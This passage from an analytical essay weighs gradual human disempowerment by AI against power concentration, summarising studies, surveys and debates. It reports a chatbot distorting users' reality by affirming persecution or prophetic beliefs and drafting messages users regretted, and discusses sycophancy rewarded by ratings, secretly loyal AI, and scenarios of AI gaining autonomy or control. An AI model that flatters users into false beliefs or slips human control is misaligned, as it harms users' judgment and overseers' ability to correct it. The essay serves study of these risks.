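In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in individual conversations. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another used a four-level scale, from none to severe, to rate the rest for three dangers: that Claude might distort the user's view of reality, make the user's moral judgments, or take over decisions that ought to reflect the user's values.

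The most common of these was severe potential to distort reality, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Claude agreed with some users that conspirators were following them, and with others that they were prophets. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three dangers appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

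Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and regretted it at once, and the study's summaries include the phrase "It wasn't me".

All these rates are rough. The AI's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The method also misses regret that users never mentioned to Claude. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from changes in the models, in their users, or in who chose to leave a rating.

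None of this shows that institutions are drifting. Someone whom a chatbot misleads about a partner still has a vote and a wage, and a worker can lose the job that gave her some influence without being misled about anything. The study did not measure effects on markets, laws or elections. Sharma and colleagues do suggest a connection, which they did not test: teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output reflected human values less well.

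The users' ratings bear more directly on Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that trained its chatbot to win such approval might weaken its customers' judgment without intending to. The evidence so far is mixed. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts to test a standard preference model, a system that scores responses during training. It neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

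### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario reinforces the loss of influence. In his view, they depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He doubts this because workers have resisted machines before. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI.

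Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be the same everywhere, because the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions. He expects many possible paths, including regulation, backlash and violent conflict. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect the technology before it arrives.

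His examples offer only limited encouragement. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that present protests are too small to halt AI, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that companies will use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A country that gives up the benefits of AI may lose ground to others, and power would then shift to the countries where people have the least influence. A state with AI-run surveillance and security forces might stop protests before they became a threat. But Kulveit and colleagues never work through a case in which resistance succeeds, and Jedlička's criticism is fair on that point.

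The argument about security forces applies only late in the process, after AI has replaced most soldiers and police. Before then, people can still vote, strike and refuse orders. They would need to object while they still had those powers, and while many of them might be getting richer.

Many Americans already object. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64 per cent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 per cent thought development was too slow. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* reports that in the midterm elections the next month, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the AI industry's campaign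 groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. So at least in this election, the industry's money did not reliably buy political power. Some AI staff and executives also want slower development.

Opposition of this kind may still miss the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe. According to Transformer's analysis, AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and strong legislation, though much more likely than before, would need President Trump's signature. The campaigns also focused on harms that voters can see. A government could respond to these with cash payments and cheaper electricity, and leave its citizens more dependent on it than before. People who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may also keep giving high ratings to chatbots that flatter them. American voters also have no say over AI in other countries. Jedlička's objection therefore makes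 a smooth, worldwide decline look unlikely, but an uneven one is still possible, in which people win some fights but lose influence overall.

### Remedies without a plan

People could lose influence this way without malevolent leaders or AI systems with secret loyalties, so screening leaders and auditing systems for these would not stop it. Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to begin by measuring the process. Statisticians could count AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, which would address the weakness in the labour-share figures. They could also track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much popular culture it produces, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

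Governments could limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more valuable the uses of AI that a rule forbids, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that acts alone may fall behind. A government that came to rely on the AI tax would also resemble a rentier state.

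They also want to strengthen people's influence through faster and more representative democratic processes, AI systems whose output people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. These measures might not be enough, because more democratic control does not help citizens whose opinions AI has already shaped. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for research into how to preserve human values and agency in a whole society of people and AI systems, which they call "ecosystem alignment". They believe intervention is still possible, but write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment".

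## Would drift disempower everyone, or leave a few people in charge?

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario that can end with no human in charge. Several critics accept much of their reasoning but expect a few owners and officials to keep their influence while most people lose theirs. The character of those few would then matter a great deal, and a sadist among them could impose the permanent tyranny that Althaus and Baumann fear.

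Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, sets out the case for this outcome in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He describes the piece as very rough notes after a couple of days with the paper.

### Who would own the machines

Davidson accepts that AI could end wages. But people would still own the machines, so the income that workers lost would go to other people, and AI could invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could copy them so cheaply that competition would push those wages down towards the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50 per cent and pass the money on. Only a small fraction of humanity would own much capital, so Davidson expects great inequality, but he doubts that everyone would lose.

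The owners would also be the main customers for culture, whether people or AIs produced it. People ruined by AI-made entertainment would lose money and status, and Davidson expects others to copy those who were visibly doing well.

A few dozen people in the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies would control the most powerful systems. They could ask truthful AI where their choices were leading. They would also be few enough, and deal with each other often enough, to agree on how to change course. Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose power through drift.

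Davidson guesses, without a calculation, that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If the chance of extreme power concentration were 20 per cent, that ratio would put the chance of everyone losing power at 2 per cent, which is still high for something that could end in extinction.

Davidson has a separate reason for leaving gradual disempowerment until later. A coup may leave no time to respond, whereas people could study a gradual process as it happened and use better AI to correct it. They could correct it only if they still had the power to act on what they learned.

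### Power in name only

Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks everyone could still lose power if it means that AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, but he agrees that the problem goes away if it means that AI carries out what humanity would want after full reflection. Davidson answered that even with the weaker kind of alignment, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

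Kulveit's main point is that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from the customs collectors of the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer has those powers. Shareholders might end up in a similar position, with income on paper and little say over it.

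Kulveit also thinks that the heads of large institutions often serve those institutions more than they control them. A government's AI would probably serve the state, and the people nominally in charge would approve whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and he expects officials and citizens to resist that. So a leader may have to choose between becoming a figurehead and acquiring the kind of personal army that Forethought warns about. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't foresee becoming figureheads and change the AI's goals.

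One commenter objected that kings hardly lost their power without noticing. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II lost his throne when he tried again. British monarchs gave up most of their remaining power peacefully, but only after further revolutions in America and France. The equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries and surrender in others, which is close to the older fear of an AI revolt. The commenter allowed that persuasion had also helped, since the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire. But writers as witty as Voltaire were scarce, whereas AI could supply equally engaging writers to every side.

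The objection is historically accurate, and the example has another weakness. The Crown's power went to Parliament and ministers, so people still held it. The example shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but Kulveit's argument also requires power to leave one group of people without passing to another. Bureaucracies that no one fully controls are a closer parallel, though even they usually answer to someone.

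Kulveit's argument about culture is stronger. Economists often take people's wants as given, but culture shapes those wants, so whoever or whatever produces most of it can influence what owners do with their money. He believes, for example, that anonymous social media accounts have influenced Elon Musk's thinking, although the people who run them have almost no money. Davidson replied that ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his influence, and that people would own the AI systems that produced culture. But ownership may not help much. People already publish clickbait because it pays, and a company with human shareholders could use AI to do the same.

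They also disagreed about property rights. Kulveit pointed out that these last only as long as a state enforces them, and Davidson answered that this is already true. But someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, whereas she might starve if people could no longer earn wages. Ordinary people would then be more vulnerable to whoever controls the state, which supports Davidson's prediction of concentrated power at least as well as Kulveit's prediction that everyone loses power.

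### If everyone had a faithful AI

A similar argument took place under the post announcing the paper. One critic asked readers to imagine that alignment worked for individuals, so that each person could have an AI that faithfully served them. The critic argued that shareholders, directors and officials would ask their AIs whether a proposed change would cost them their power, and vote against any that would. They wouldn't need to cooperate, because selfishness would be enough to keep some people in control.

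One of the paper's authors disagreed in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, arguing that even fully faithful personal AI might fail to solve collective action problems in people's favour. It could correctly tell a chief executive that the race was heading for disaster, but that the company would go bankrupt if it were the only one to drop out.

A defender of the paper proposed a simple model in which two teams of people and AI compete and the more powerful one survives. The first team tells its AI to do whatever it takes to win, while the second also insists that its people stay in charge. The defender expected the first team to win and its people to lose control. The critic replied that a faithful AI could compete just as hard for the second team and still let its people decide how to use what it gained, so their condition would put the team at almost no disadvantage.

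The critic then considered the case where alignment is still unsolved. Suppose the careful team is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and pauses for a month to do safety research that has a 50 per cent chance of success. It wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, a one-in-three chance, so its chance of winning with AI it can trust is one in six. Without the pause, it would have had an even chance of winning. That is a large loss, but if the other team wins, the disaster comes from AI that nobody aligned, which is a more familiar danger than drift.

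Much of this disagreement is about whether keeping control takes resources once or slows growth permanently. In an invented example, two blocs begin with equal resources. If one gives up 5 per cent of its resources and then grows as fast as the other, it keeps 48.7 per cent of the total. If it instead grows by 20 per cent a year while the other grows by 25 per cent, its share falls to 30.7 per cent after 20 years and 11.5 per cent after 50. The paper's defender expected the disadvantage to persist because checking that AI is trustworthy is expensive and reckless competitors will skip it.

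Faithful AI might also do exactly what unwise people ask. If someone doesn't want to question a cherished belief, his assistant could respect that wish and let him come to ruin. The critic's side could answer that people who do listen to their assistants would keep their influence, so humanity would lose some control but not all of it. The critic admitted that the typical person shouldn't find this reassuring.

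### A story in which the owners lose too

Another commenter asked for a concrete scenario, even a simplified one, in which each step was plausible and no shareholder, dictator or corrupt politician came out on top. It would have to end with AI systems settling the stars in pursuit of aims that no human shared, while the remaining people slowly starved. The commenter asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why a politician couldn't win an election by pointing out that everyone was starving.

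One of the paper's authors expected limits on AI rights to be the first safeguard to fail. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the paper, suggests a reason in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Many people, he says, will choose to make their AI fully autonomous because a system that doesn't have to consult anyone is more efficient. If such systems could also hold property, Davidson could no longer assume that all the income would go to people.

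Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the argument, and found it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds more that adapt their models. The AI systems spend some resources on aims that are worthless to people, though they don't seek power. Companies that tolerate this gain an advantage. Their owners come to believe that AI deserves to follow its own preferences, and many people choose assistants that play down the danger. Others still pay for truthful AI, but they start fewer companies and their share of the economy shrinks.

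This explains how shareholders could lose, since they give up control for short-term gain and then adopt beliefs that justify doing so. But it requires somewhat misaligned AI and far more competitors than Davidson thinks likely. It is also unclear whether the AI would stay only somewhat misaligned for years while millions of AI systems worked on the problem.

### How drift could prepare the way for a coup

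Both camps rely on the premise that coups and drift become easier when rulers no longer need people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. An AI workforce could make that many people unnecessary, whether its owner was planning a coup or only cutting costs.

Rose Hadshar, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, uses these figures in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, where she combines deliberate power grabs, economic forces that make a few people enormously rich, and "epistemic interference", or damage to people's ability to understand events and act together. Each makes the others easier. Wealth buys political influence, which helps someone prepare a power grab, and a confused public is slow to resist. She says experts disagree about which of the three matters most.

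In Hadshar's fictional example, the US government fears that China will overtake it and puts all American AI development under one council. A company called Apex supplies the council's AI. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal is dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger are told that it serves the national interest. Although the process began with fear of China, AI executives have used it to their advantage, and by 2035 they could seize the council outright but have no need to.

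A few people could take control even if elections continued. In a December 2025 interview, Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi that jobless voters might choose whichever candidate promised the best payments while a small group decided foreign policy and investment. Qureshi said she was more worried by people who deliberately work towards a bad outcome than by structural forces. Hadshar was unsure how sharp that distinction is, but said she would agree if she had to choose. She expected powerful people to act strategically.

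Her account also explains why character would matter more after such a change. Autocrats torture and censor partly to stay in power. A ruler nobody could remove would have less need to, but might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. People who keep power through drift may be less dangerous than those willing to stage a coup, but 80,000 Hours warns that even well-meaning rulers would have little reason to consider anyone else once their position was secure.

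### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to compare 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For risks within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030.

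Catastrophe, the highest level, meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. Under business as usual, the average estimates for competitive dynamics and governance failure were between 14 and 17 per cent. The estimates for power centralisation and for malicious use of weapons and cyberattacks were slightly higher.

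| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The intervals overlap too much for the study to rank the risks from bad actors and competition. The last column is more informative. The experts thought that practical, affordable measures would more than halve the risk from competition but reduce the risk from power centralisation by only about two fifths. This comparison is also uncertain, because the researchers left the measures vague and each expert may have imagined different ones.

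The categories also don't match the two sides of the dispute. Competition is a cause and a cyberattack is a kind of harm, so an arms race that ended in a cyberattack could count towards both categories. Power centralisation covers coups as well as drift. $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so these estimates are weak evidence about extinction or permanent loss of control.

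Even with better categories, expert judgement couldn't settle the matter, because nobody has a record of past cases to check it against. Saeri and colleagues note that experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. They also suspect that experts find it easier to imagine a catastrophic attack than a catastrophic social change. That would bias the results against Kulveit's view, as would the survey's five-year limit if drift takes longer.

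### Remedies that help with both, and remedies that conflict

Someone who mainly fears a would-be dictator will want to screen leaders and limit who controls AI, while someone whose main worry is drift will want to change incentives and make sure people are still needed.

That last aim is the most contested. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions in human hands once there is strong evidence that AI would make them better and in people's interests. Mowshowitz would like such rules to work but doubts they would. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he asks what human oversight is worth if the overseers don't understand the decisions and lose their jobs when they slow things down. If the law stopped AI from owning assets, he expects many people would agree to act as nominal owners on its behalf.

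Some measures would help against both dangers. If legislatures, courts and auditors have AI as good as the executive's, they can make it harder for a president to stage a coup and can keep up with decisions that would otherwise pass to machines. Transparency about what AI can do, protection for whistleblowers, and tools that help people reason and organise would make it harder to plot in secret and easier to notice gradual change. Hadshar admits that tools for organising would also help plotters.

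The two views conflict most sharply over central control of AI. A single national or international project could end the race, and with it the pressure to cut corners on safety. It would also give whoever ran it the exclusive access that makes one of Forethought's coup scenarios possible. 80,000 Hours adds that a contest to control such a project could make governments and companies more reckless before it existed. Dividing AI among many developers makes control of any one of them less valuable, but it means more competitors must agree to slow down. Davidson's reassurance about drift depends on only a few people needing to coordinate, but that same concentration of control would make a coup worth attempting.

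Oversight can reduce the danger from one group while increasing it from another. If officials supervise AI companies closely, an executive will find it harder to seize power, but a president may find it easier. Hadshar gave Qureshi a less obvious example. A company might secretly build in a way to disable its AI if a government tried to use it for a coup. An audit for secret loyalties would also remove that protection.

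A common limit on how fast separate developers can advance AI would avoid some of this, provided that courts, legislators and outside auditors could all check how the government enforced it. It would ease the race between them without giving one person all the best AI, but it would only slow the replacement of workers.
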